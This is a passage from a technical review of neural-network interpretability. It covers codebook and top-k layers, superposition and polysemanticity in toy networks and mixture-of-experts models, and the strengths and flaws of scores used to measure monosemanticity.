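Not every entry was monosemantic. Several states often activated the same entry, and a few entries showed no discernible pattern. Tamkin and colleagues measured the proportion of *pure* entries, which are active for only one state or one combination of a state and a digit. That proportion was very high in the first layer and declined in later ones. States that shared an entry had much more similar next-digit distributions than random pairs of states. The researchers suggest that later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next digit.

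We would expect this from the formula for the loss that merging adds, and in this task much of the merging adds none. Each state has ten successors, which begin with an average of 6.86 different digits, so more than half of the combinations of a state and a first digit must leave only one possible second digit. For example, if 59 is the only successor of 40 that begins with a 5, then a 5 after state 40 must be followed by a 9. Every other combination that makes 9 certain requires the same prediction, so a single entry could represent them all without increasing the loss.

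The merging in this experiment therefore differs from the unavoidable merging in Anthropic's one-neuron example. The last MLP codebook had only 247 active entries, but another 9,753 were available at the start of training. Dead entries may have created a real shortage during training, but nominal width alone still did not ensure one feature per unit. An entry that looks polysemantic in terms of states may also be monosemantic in terms of the next digit.

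#### Language models

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to a one-layer model trained on children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. They used k = 8 or more, so combinations of entries were again possible. In the larger model, attention codebooks with k = 8 raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, close to the 2.72 of a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. With k = 64 the loss was 2.55. MLP codebooks raised the loss more, to 3.03 even at k = 100. Product quantisation reduced this to 2.57 by dividing each MLP output into 16 parts with k = 64 for each, so up to 1,024 entries could be active per token.

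Some entries had clear meanings, such as months after a preposition, names beginning with B, or years in the 2000s. For a selection of simple patterns, the entries were over 30% more precise than the best individual neurons. This comparison favours the entries because the researchers chose patterns that an entry already seemed to represent, though they searched the whole network for the best neuron each time. These results are weaker evidence about a typical entry. In the one-layer model, a few entries were active extremely often and many almost never.

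Steering partly tests whether an entry has the same meaning in different combinations. The researchers identified entries for topics in several attention heads and activated them while the model generated text. Replacing one of the eight active entries in each codebook with a topic entry raised the proportion of Wikipedia-style texts that mentioned video games from 2.5% to 55%, and replacing all eight with copies of the topic entry raised it to 75%. For songs, the proportion rose from 20% to 32.5% with one entry replaced and to 85% with all eight replaced. A single topic entry therefore had some effect alongside seven others, as we would expect from a compositional code, but the experiment covered only a few hand-picked topics and measured success by searching for particular words.

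The researchers acknowledge that combinations of entries could still represent features. For example, entries 1 and 2 together might represent happiness, while entries 1 and 3 represent cars. They argue that choosing entries by cosine similarity makes complicated combinations difficult, but simple ones seem possible. If the entries have equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, the sum of entries 1 and 2 has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each of them and much less with the others. A layer with k = 2 would then select entries 1 and 2 for this input, and entries 1 and 3 for the sum of those two.

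Training also changed the original networks. When the researchers froze the network for the state-machine task and trained only its attention codebooks, 58% of transitions were valid, compared with 96% when they trained everything. The codebooks therefore show what a network can learn when it has to use discrete codes, but they are less informative about how the original network represented the same features.

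### Codebook methods from 2025 and 2026

Later work on interpretability often leaves the language model unchanged. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) presents an alternative to finding concepts by ordinary clustering of a model's hidden states. An encoder maps each hidden state from one layer to a single winning codebook entry, and a decoder reconstructs the state. After training, the method averages the encoded states assigned to each entry and treats that average, together with the associated tokens, as a concept. Leaving the language model unchanged preserves its performance, but the entries are trained to reconstruct the model's activations and are not part of its computation. Each token also belongs to only one concept, so the method cannot use separate entries for a token's meaning and its grammatical role.

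*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tests whether codebook entries correspond to labels in text-classification datasets. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, average purity was between 0.60 and 0.76, above the random baseline. In a negative film review, the word *entertainment* activated an entry that had 91% of its tokens from negative reviews. In a positive review, the same word activated a different entry, with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. The entries thus capture some context as well as the word itself.

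These purity scores show that the codebook retains information about the labels, but they do not show whether each entry represents one feature. An entry with a purity of 0.60 need not be polysemantic, since it could represent only actors' names, which appear in both positive and negative reviews. An entry that combines unrelated complaints about acting and sound could have perfect purity for negative reviews.

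*REAL* (2025) uses several winners to find attention heads related to a particular behaviour. An encoder compresses a head's activation, divides the result into parts and assigns each part to its nearest codebook entry. An additional training objective makes the codes separate activations that promote the behaviour from those that inhibit it. Each head is represented by a sequence of entries, as in product quantisation, so the distinction can be stored in one entry or in a combination of several. Interventions like those described earlier would be needed to test whether a single entry has a consistent meaning, even if the whole sequence predicts the behaviour well.

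## Small trained networks with known features

Dataset labels, such as positive and negative reviews, only roughly match the features a language model uses. In a toy network, the experimenter generates the data and so knows every feature. If each feature has its own input, the weights into the hidden layer form a table with one row per unit and one column per feature, and a polysemantic unit's row has several large entries. The best-known toy networks have no top-k layer, so they show which codes gradient descent finds when nothing fixes the number of active units. Only some of those codes would still work under a top-k rule.

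### Rare features and shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The loss was the squared error, weighted by an importance that fell by 20% from each feature to the next. Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without any neuron being shared between features. The researchers then raised the probability that each feature was zero.

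| Probability that a feature is present | Average number present | Hidden neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | 30 | All monosemantic |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A few highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | Polysemantic neurons shared by more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All highly polysemantic |

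In the middle of this range, the most important features tended to have their own neurons while the others shared. The steep decline in importance probably helped produce this division, since the twentieth feature is only about 1% as important as the first. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several more. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to anyone who examines only its strongest activations.

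A smaller network, trained to reproduce ten features through five neurons, shows the shared codes more clearly. Elhage and colleagues kept the best of 1,000 training runs at each feature frequency. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At lower frequencies, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. When each feature was present in 4% of inputs or fewer, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the arbitrary pair code described earlier, and it emerged from gradient descent without being specified in advance. The task is somewhat artificial, however, because copying features doesn't require a ReLU, and training produces networks that bypass it wherever possible.

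These experiments vary feature sparsity, not the activation sparsity that a top-k rule imposes. But in the last rows of the table, most inputs contain one feature or none, so even a small k would allow several active units per feature. A top-k layer can therefore accommodate shared codes under the same conditions that favour them.

Some mechanisms that let features share a unit also need more than one active unit. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that receives feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and passes them on with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right strength, but A also adds four times its value to B's output, while B adds only a quarter of its value to A's. Another neuron strongly inhibits B's output when A is present, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. Under a top-k rule, both neurons would have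 to be among the k winners, so a layer with k = 1 could not do this.

Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from these toy networks but raised the loss. With the width fixed, the penalty made neurons cleaner partly because the networks, in effect, dropped features below a certain importance. In preliminary comparisons, Elhage and colleagues found that dedicated neurons reduced the loss more per activation used than superposition did, though the gap closed in the limit.

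An L1 penalty increases with every activation, so it penalizes a code with six active units more than a code with one. A top-k rule allows up to k active units without penalty and no more. If an input has one feature and k = 8, the layer can use all eight units for that feature without penalty. We therefore expect the top-k rule to push less strongly toward dedicated units than L1 does whenever inputs contain far fewer than k features.

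### Different codes with the same loss

The loss does not always determine which code a network learns. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a network to recover the features. On average, eight features were present at a time. In the main experiments, the hidden layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features.

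A neuron's score is its strongest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its responses to all features, with each feature activated alone at full strength. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and neurons scoring above 0.999 were counted as monosemantic. Networks trained with different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic and responded to a large fraction of the features.

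The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias of −1 keeps a ReLU neuron's output at zero until its weighted input exceeds 1, which filters out weak interference from other features. To encourage monosemanticity, Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1 and let them decay slowly so that neurons could begin to learn. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. An L1 penalty on the activations produced about the same monosemanticity but a slightly higher loss.

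A top-k layer also applies a threshold, so there is some reason to expect it to favour the monosemantic solutions. But even the most monosemantic networks still had a group of highly polysemantic neurons: 65 for 64-dimensional inputs, 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons computed a roughly linear function of the input that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. A top-k layer with k = 8 could not keep such a group active on every input, so it would have to compute this function another way or do without it.

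With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases were more monosemantic but had slightly higher losses than the others, whereas their losses were lower when there were more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that networks become polysemantic because they have too few neurons. In a version of the task that also required computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses than others of the same size, but training had to be set up more carefully to produce them.

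The effect of feature frequency seems to contradict the results of Elhage and colleagues. Here, neurons became more polysemantic as features became *more* common. This began when about 16 features were present on average, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128. But the two tasks fail in different ways. When 128 features are squeezed into 64 numbers, the input no longer contains enough information to recover them exactly, and extra hidden neurons cannot restore it. With 40 neurons for 100 features, there are too few neurons to go around, and rare features can share them with little interference. Monosemantic neurons did become less common at very low frequencies in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues too, but slower bias decay brought many of them back, so this was mostly an effect of the training schedule.

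### Collisions by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) traces the incidental polysemanticity mentioned earlier to the random starting weights, rather than to the best use of a layer. An online report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the experiment in detail. The network reproduces N features through n hidden units, with n at least as large as N, and each training input contains exactly one feature. The network has the same weights into and out of the hidden layer, a ReLU at the output, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations.

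At the start, every feature has a small random weight to every unit. Gradient descent strengthens these weights in proportion to their size, while the L1 penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and the rest shrink to zero. The threshold rises as this happens, until each feature has a single unit, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

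Two features begin with the same favourite unit with probability 1/n. There are about N²/2 pairs of features, so about N²/(2n) pairs collide. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so each feature also triggers the other's output, and training pushes at least one of them off the unit. In the other half the signs differ. One feature makes the unit positive, the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU removes the error. Nothing then separates them, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

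N² / (4n).

For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths followed the formula closely. Reducing the number of polysemantic units to one would take a layer of about 16,000. But with ten units per feature, only about 5% of features would share a unit.

The L1 penalty removed superposition from the networks of Elhage and colleagues, but here it creates the polysemantic units. Both results make sense because the penalty pushes each feature toward a single unit but doesn't determine which one, so two features may end up on the same unit by chance.

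A top-k rule would prevent the collisions in this experiment, because they depend on a unit being strongly negative for one of its two features, and the rule does not select strongly negative activations. If both features make the unit positive, they interfere, and reducing the loss favors separating them. But *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could share a unit harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and can be distinguished by context. The top-k rule might make chance matter more, because only the units that happen to be selected early receive gradients.

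A reader of the report predicted that chance sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together, because collisions would then increase the loss. One of the researchers agreed that the result depends on features not appearing together, but argued that most unrelated features rarely do so in practice. Another possible remedy is to copy a polysemantic unit, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

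### Combinations found in trained weights

Chance collisions produce single units with two meanings, but they do not show that networks use sets of units as codes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for such sets in small networks trained by gradient descent to compute Boolean expressions, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". They sorted the weights by sign and searched for patterns. In their theory, the inputs of a feature share a set of hidden neurons, called its *feature channel*, as in the construction by Adler and Shavit described earlier.

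In a network with 16 hidden neurons, the channel for one clause (a part of the expression such as "A and B") consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The neurons were polysemantic even when the expression had only eight clauses and each clause could have had two neurons to itself. Errors began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. So gradient descent can produce a combinatorial code even when units are not scarce. However, the networks did not limit how many neurons could be active. Under top-k competition, a six-neuron channel would need k to be at least 6 for a single clause.

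The ICLR 2026 version of *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* reports complete explanations of several small networks from their weights alone, without recording activations or training another network. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have since used the method in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* to study whether networks retain knowledge that researchers tried to remove. They describe it as designed for two-layer networks, so it does not yet provide comparable evidence about large language models.

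It is hard to prove that a network computes with shared neurons. One toy model appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than a network could reach by handling only 50 of the features. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the model mixed its inputs through a noisy residual stream, which probably explains its lower loss.

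Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose network served as an early example of shared codes, removed this connection and also changed the loss. On average, two of the 100 features were present at a time. Under squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the others. Under the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, which is possible with 50 neurons only if features share them.

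The exponent matters because it changes how one large error compares with many small ones. One error of 1 and 16 errors of 0.25 both give a total squared error of 1. With the fourth power, the single large error still gives 1, but the 16 small ones give about 0.06, so the total is lower when errors are spread across many features. Every exponent above 2 that was tested led to shared codes.

The codes were easy to read, because each feature had large positive weights to a *codeword* of 5 to 7 neurons and small negative weights to the other neurons. To check that the codewords explained the network's performance, the researchers rebuilt it from the codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. They computed the outgoing weights from these by a standard matrix inversion. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times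 the original's. They then replaced the learned codewords with codes they had designed.

| Codewords in the rebuilt network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Learned in training | 1.13 |
| Designed, with equal sharing and little overlap | 1.12 |
| Random, adjusted to reduce overlap | 1.36 |
| Designed, with equal sharing only | 1.67 |
| Random | 1.90 |

A designed code with little overlap works as well as the learned one, so it does not matter which neurons a feature uses as long as the codewords overlap little. This is arbitrary assignment in the sense used earlier. It was expected here because the features were independent and shared no properties from which the network could compose codewords.

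This network is already fairly sparse without a top-k rule. One feature activates about six of the 50 neurons, and two features activate about 11 after allowing for overlap. Adding a top-k rule with k = 12 would therefore leave most of the code intact. The code could not work with k = 2, because two of a feature's six neurons would not reliably identify that feature even if it were the only one present.

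### Selecting among small experts

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than dense models, which use every unit on every input. Elhage and colleagues reason that superposition uses neurons that would otherwise be idle most of the time, and that a mixture of experts already avoids computing those idle neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this prediction on a toy task in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*.

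Chaudhari and colleagues' network had to compress 100 equally important features and then reconstruct them. Each of the k selected experts compressed the input into one or more hidden dimensions and produced its own reconstruction, and the output was a weighted average of these reconstructions. They compared a dense network that had 20 hidden dimensions with three networks that split 20 dimensions among experts: four experts with five dimensions each and k = 1, ten with two each and k = 2, and 20 with one each and k = 5.

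The last arrangement is close to a top-k layer with n = 20, N = 100 and k = 5, since each expert has a single hidden unit. But a separate set of router weights determines which units are selected, and a selected unit may have a negative activation.

To measure superposition, Chaudhari and colleagues estimated the number of features per dimension. They added the squared lengths of the features' weight vectors in an expert and divided by the number of dimensions. The squared length is about 1 if the expert represents the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it. A result above 1 indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest values. Values fell as the number of experts increased, and the mixtures tended to stay near 1.

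The result for k = 5 is hard to interpret because of how the formula averages over experts. It weights each expert by a quantity that the paper describes both as the probability of being selected and as the average gating weight, then divides the total by k. This gives a proper average if the quantity is the selection probability, since those probabilities add up to k. But gating weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by 5 would make five features per dimension look like one. The lengths are also harder to compare, because an expert that contributes only a fifth of the output needs longer weight vectors to reproduce a feature at full strength. The comparison between the dense network and the four experts with k = 1 avoids both problems, and the mixture still had fewer features per dimension.

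Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" in a different sense, for features that overlap little with others, whether or not they align with individual neurons. In an expert with five dimensions, features could be perpendicular and still involve all five neurons. An expert with one dimension has only one possible axis, so superposition within it does mean that the unit is polysemantic. But the measure applies to each expert separately. With twenty experts and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible sets of active experts, and the study does not test whether particular sets encode particular features.

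The dense network reconstructed the features better than the mixtures did at every level of sparsity. The mixture with 20 experts came closest, which Chaudhari and colleagues take as a sign that interpretability and performance need not conflict. However, the networks were matched only in the size of their main weight matrices, which total 2,000 weights per network. With 20 experts, the router adds another 2,000 weights and the experts' separate output biases add 2,000 parameters, while the dense network has only 100 biases. Some of the improvement with more experts may come from these extra parameters.

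Selecting experts did not guarantee that they represented features separately. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions and k = 1. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without substantial overlap, 387 represented one, and 152 represented two or more. Starting the router with particular features assigned to each expert reduced the 461 to 335. In a different network whose features were all equally important, the experts put every feature in superposition.

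Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that enough experts can always remove superposition if the number of features present at once has a fixed limit. Their construction gives each possible combination of features its own expert. With 100 features and five present at a time, this takes about 75 million experts. The construction resembles the lookup table that a layer with k = 1 and unlimited width can form. It therefore shows that hard selection permits clean units, but it provides little evidence about what training will produce at a practical width.

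### A missing experiment

No published toy experiment seems to put a top-k rule directly on the hidden neurons of a network with known features and vary k, n and N separately. The state-machine experiment of Tamkin and colleagues comes close, but it did not vary k independently of codebook size, and its detailed analysis of individual entries covered only k = 1.

The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim would be a good starting point because its code without top-k is already known. An experimenter could keep the 100 features, with two present on average, and replace the hidden ReLU with a top-k rule followed by a ReLU. The ReLU matters because, with only one feature present and k = 12, the top-k rule would also select about six units outside that feature's codeword, and the ReLU would set their small negative activations to zero. Four settings would distinguish between the main explanations.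 The expected results in the table are inferred from the experiments above.

| Units (n) | k | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | Codewords of about six units, as without top-k |
| 50 | 2 | Merged units under the fourth-power loss; about half of the features ignored under squared error |
| 200 | 2 | Mostly one feature per unit, with some sharing by chance |
| 200 | 12 | Unclear |

The last setting would be the most informative because it has enough units for every feature to have its own, and also enough winners to encode features in combinations. The results of Jermyn and colleagues suggest that many units would be monosemantic, at least with suitable starting weights. The feature channels of Adler and colleagues suggest that features would still be spread over shared units. If sharing persisted at n = 200 but disappeared as k fell from 12 to 2, the limit on active units would explain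 the monosemantic units. If it disappeared at both values of k once n was large enough, width would be the better explanation.

The experiment should also vary how often features occur together while keeping their individual frequencies constant. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that polysemantic latents in sparse autoencoders result from features that often occur together, whether or not they are positively correlated. But Lecomte and colleagues found chance collisions when features never occurred together. Both could be right, because using one unit for two features that often occur together saves one of the k places, and features that never occur together can share a unit without interference.

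Each setting would need runs with several learning rates and random starting points, since networks with equal losses can encode features differently. A comparison network with an L1 penalty, tuned to the same average number of active units, would show whether the hard limit has any effect beyond sparsity. The experimenter would also have to count dead units, which reduce the usable width. N should go well beyond 100. Ivanitskiy and colleagues characterise superposition as a regime with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, and 100 features in 50 units barely fits that description. With 10,000 features in 50 units and k = 2, there are only 1,225 pairs of units, too few for each feature to have its own.

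## How monosemanticity is measured

An experimenter can compare each unit in a toy network with a list of the true features, but no such list exists for a network trained on real text or images. Any claim that such a network's units are monosemantic therefore depends on a score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) points out that researchers do not agree on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Most scores also measure one unit at a time, so they cannot distinguish combinatorial superposition from merged units.

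### Automated interpretation

In the standard procedure, which Steven Bills and others at OpenAI published in 2023, a language model reads excerpts that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description of them. A judge, usually another language model, then sees only the description and predicts the unit's activity on new excerpts. For the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues had the judge predict whether the unit was active or silent on each of 20 new excerpts. The unit was active on ten, drawn in proportion to activation strength, and silent on the other ten. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

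Suppose a unit responds to French text and, less often, to text about loud noises, but its description mentions only French. A typical test has ten excerpts that activate the unit, nine in French and one about a noise, and ten that leave it silent. Using the description, the judge labels the nine French excerpts correctly and the noise excerpt wrongly. If none of the silent excerpts is in French, the judge labels all ten of those correctly too. The unit scores 19/20, or 0.95, even though it is polysemantic.

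If a fraction r of the active draws belongs to a meaning that the description omits, the expected score is 1 − r/2. Even a unit with two equally frequent meanings has an expected score of 0.75 when the description covers only one of them. If the omitted meaning makes up 1% of the active draws, about 90% of tests contain no example of it, and the unit gets a perfect score on those tests.

Drawing excerpts by activation strength makes weak meanings even harder to detect. If a meaning accounts for 30% of a unit's activations, but those activations are a third as strong as the rest, only 12.5% of the drawn excerpts will have that meaning, and the expected score is 0.94. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma language model that has a score of 0.93 but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *NeuronScope* by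 sorting a neuron's activations into groups with similar meanings before refining a description of each group. This uncovered meanings that a single description had missed.

A description can also be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so checking only those images would not show that the description is too broad. Checking only whether dogs activate the neuron would not show that "dog" is too narrow. Dividing the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

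Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five reliably gave the altered labels a lower score. Sampling the most active inputs plus some random ones is a common way to save computation, but it failed the test.

A balanced test like the one above has a similar weakness in that it favours rarely active units. Suppose a unit responds only to polar bears, which appear in one input in 10,000, while animals appear in one in 100. Ten random inputs that don't activate the unit will contain no animal about 90% of the time. The description "animals" therefore usually gets a perfect score, although only 1% of inputs with animals activate the unit.

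Sampling all inputs at random creates the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that is active on about 0.01% of tokens, for mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A small random sample will probably contain neither, so a judge that always predicts the unit is inactive will be completely accurate, and the sample won't test the unit's description.

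In their alternative, the judge ranks three inputs that activate the unit weakly, moderately and strongly. They compared methods on 80 synthetic units, each with a correct description and one that swapped the moderate and strong inputs. Ranking favoured the correct description for all 80 units, while active-or-silent labels did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang also object to weighting all units equally when averaging their scores, because a few units account for a disproportionate share of the activity. In the sparse autoencoders they examined, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The average can therefore be high even when the most active units score poorly.

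### Sparse probing

Probing starts from a feature instead of a unit. The researcher labels which inputs contain the feature and trains a linear probe to predict the labels. In *k-sparse probing*, the probe may use at most k units. This k is unrelated to the number of winners in a top-k layer, so we call it q.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used this method to look for over 100 features in seven language models without top-k layers. They measured success by

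F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of inputs containing the feature that the classifier labels positive. With q = 1, high recall and low precision suggest that the unit is polysemantic or represents a broader feature. Low recall and high precision suggest that it represents a narrower feature, such as French nouns instead of French text.

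A neuron with a high F1 for one feature may also respond to others. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

A neuron can have a high F1 on a balanced test even if most of its activations are for something other than the tested feature. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 title tokens, 1,200 heading tokens and a million other tokens, and a neuron responds to every title and heading token and to no others. A test with all the title tokens and 1,000 random non-title tokens will contain only about one heading token, so the neuron's F1 for titles is almost 1. In the whole corpus, however, only 45% of its activations are for titles.

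Choosing the best of many units can also produce good scores by chance. If 8,192 units each classified 20 labelled inputs at random, we would expect one or two of them to get at least 18 right. Testing the chosen unit on new inputs, as Gurnee and colleagues did, removes this error. But a wider layer still offers more candidates, so its best unit may match a given feature more closely even if its typical unit is no more monosemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares each neuron's score with the distribution of scores expected by chance.

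### Token entropy

*Token entropy* measures how widely a unit's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Takahashi and colleagues add up the unit's activation on each token in a text and divide by its total activation. If p_d is the resulting share for token d, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_d ln p_d.

A unit that responds to only one token has a token entropy of 0. One that responds equally to two unrelated tokens has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. A unit that responds equally to 5,000 French tokens has an entropy of 8.5, although it may represent only one feature. Token entropy measures how many tokens activate a unit, not whether they have anything in common. Rarely active units again have an advantage in small samples, since 100 activations cannot give an entropy above ln 100, or 4.6.

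The score also doesn't account for different senses of the same word. A neuron that responds only to *bank* has zero entropy even if it doesn't distinguish riverbanks from financial institutions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 67.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 that detected particular words didn't distinguish between the words' senses. Whether such a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether we count the word or its meaning as the feature.

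Takahashi and colleagues therefore also calculate *semantic entropy*. They select the tokens with the highest average activations, compare the meaning vectors of each pair, and sort the pairs into bins by similarity. The score is the entropy of this distribution, with common tokens weighted more heavily. But the entropy doesn't depend on which bins are full, so it is low both for synonyms and for tokens that are all equally unrelated. In both cases, almost all pairs fall into one bin.

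### Separation and coherence

Another method measures how well a unit's activation strength separates labelled concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take a list of C concepts, such as four news topics, and estimate the distribution of the unit's activations for each. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between these distributions and convert it to a score from 0 to 1:

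D = √(JSD / log₂ C).

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A unit with activations of 1 for sport, 2 for business, 3 for politics and 4 for science would therefore score 1, although it is polysemantic by the definition used here. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this score because they regard a unit with clearly separated activations as possibly monosemantic.

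They also assign a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept on the list, so meanings outside the list do not lower its score. A rarely active unit may get this score by chance. With four equally common topics, a unit active on just two random articles has a 25% chance of a perfect score. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) similarly warns that sparse features may seem to separate facts only because each fact activates so few of them.

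A coherence score needs no labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced one that compares the images that activate a unit. Let aᵢ be the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ the similarity of images i and j according to a separate image model. The score is

Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

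where both sums run over all pairs of images. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between images with the same meaning and 0.2 between images with different meanings. A unit with one meaning scores 0.8. If a second meaning accounts for 10% of equally strong activations, the score is still 0.69, and at 1% it is 0.79.

Weak activations count for even less because the formula multiplies them together. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent whose strongest activations are all for polar bears and ice, while weaker ones include sports and food. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) looks for separate meanings more directly, by dividing a unit's activating examples into two clusters and measuring how much the clusters differ.

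The result also depends on the image model. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so a unit that responded at random would look much more coherent in CLIP. They instead compare which latents each pair of images activates, dividing the number of latents active for both images by the number active for at least one.

Neither version works well for compositional codes. A red car and a red apple have little in common except their colour, so a unit that represents only red may have a low coherence score. A unit that represents red apples would score higher, even though it is less useful for a task that depends on colour.

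### Criteria that can disagree

These scores use different definitions of a monosemantic unit. An online essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, points out that much of this work assumes each represented variable has a single meaning, and that this assumption is hard to state precisely. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria in the literature and argues that the same unit can meet one and fail another. The table below applies these criteria to units from earlier sections.

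| Criterion | "Red" unit in a compositional code | Merged unit for cat faces and car fronts, which need the same output | Unit for French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its inputs are coherent | Doubtful, if objects differ in other ways | No | Yes |
| It reliably detects one concept | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has a short description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a single causal role | Yes | Yes | Yes, if later layers treat all French alike |
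| Splitting it would not improve the explanation | Yes | Yes, for explaining the output | No, if the explanation needs to separate nouns from verbs |

According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, only the last two criteria define monosemanticity. The others either provide inconclusive evidence of it or describe how easily people can understand the unit. On this view, the merged unit would be monosemantic because the network uses it as a single variable. Someone who defines features by the objects in the input would call the same unit polysemantic. The same disagreement applies to the codebook entries of Tamkin and colleagues that combined states with similar predictions. Which definition to use depends on whether the explanation is about the network's inputs or its computation.

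Several units may share one feature even if each appears monosemantic. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in a top-k sparse autoencoder, one active for *the* and the other for possessives such as *whose*. They were active 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Adding either latent's output direction to the language model changed its predictions in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the two effects. Scores based on inputs would count these latents as separate features. The latents are rarely active together and each has much the same effect alone, so this is not combinatorial superposition.

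### Testing combinations of units

Detecting combinatorial superposition requires examining units together. Gurnee and colleagues found a likely example in a language model without top-k layers. Three neurons responded to the phrase "social security", and each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed token combination.

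A successful probe with q = 3 doesn't prove superposition. A layer might represent athletes with separate units for footballers, hockey players and baseball players, or represent living female footballers by combining units for "living", "female" and "football". Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which units are active together. In the first case, only one of the three units should respond to each athlete, while in the second, all three should respond to a living female footballer. To distinguish the second case from superposition, a researcher has to check whether each unit keeps its meaning in other combinations.

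*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that combinations of units matched meanings much better than the best single units in three models. This result could reflect either composition or superposition. Searching combinations also offers many more chances to find a good match than searching single units.

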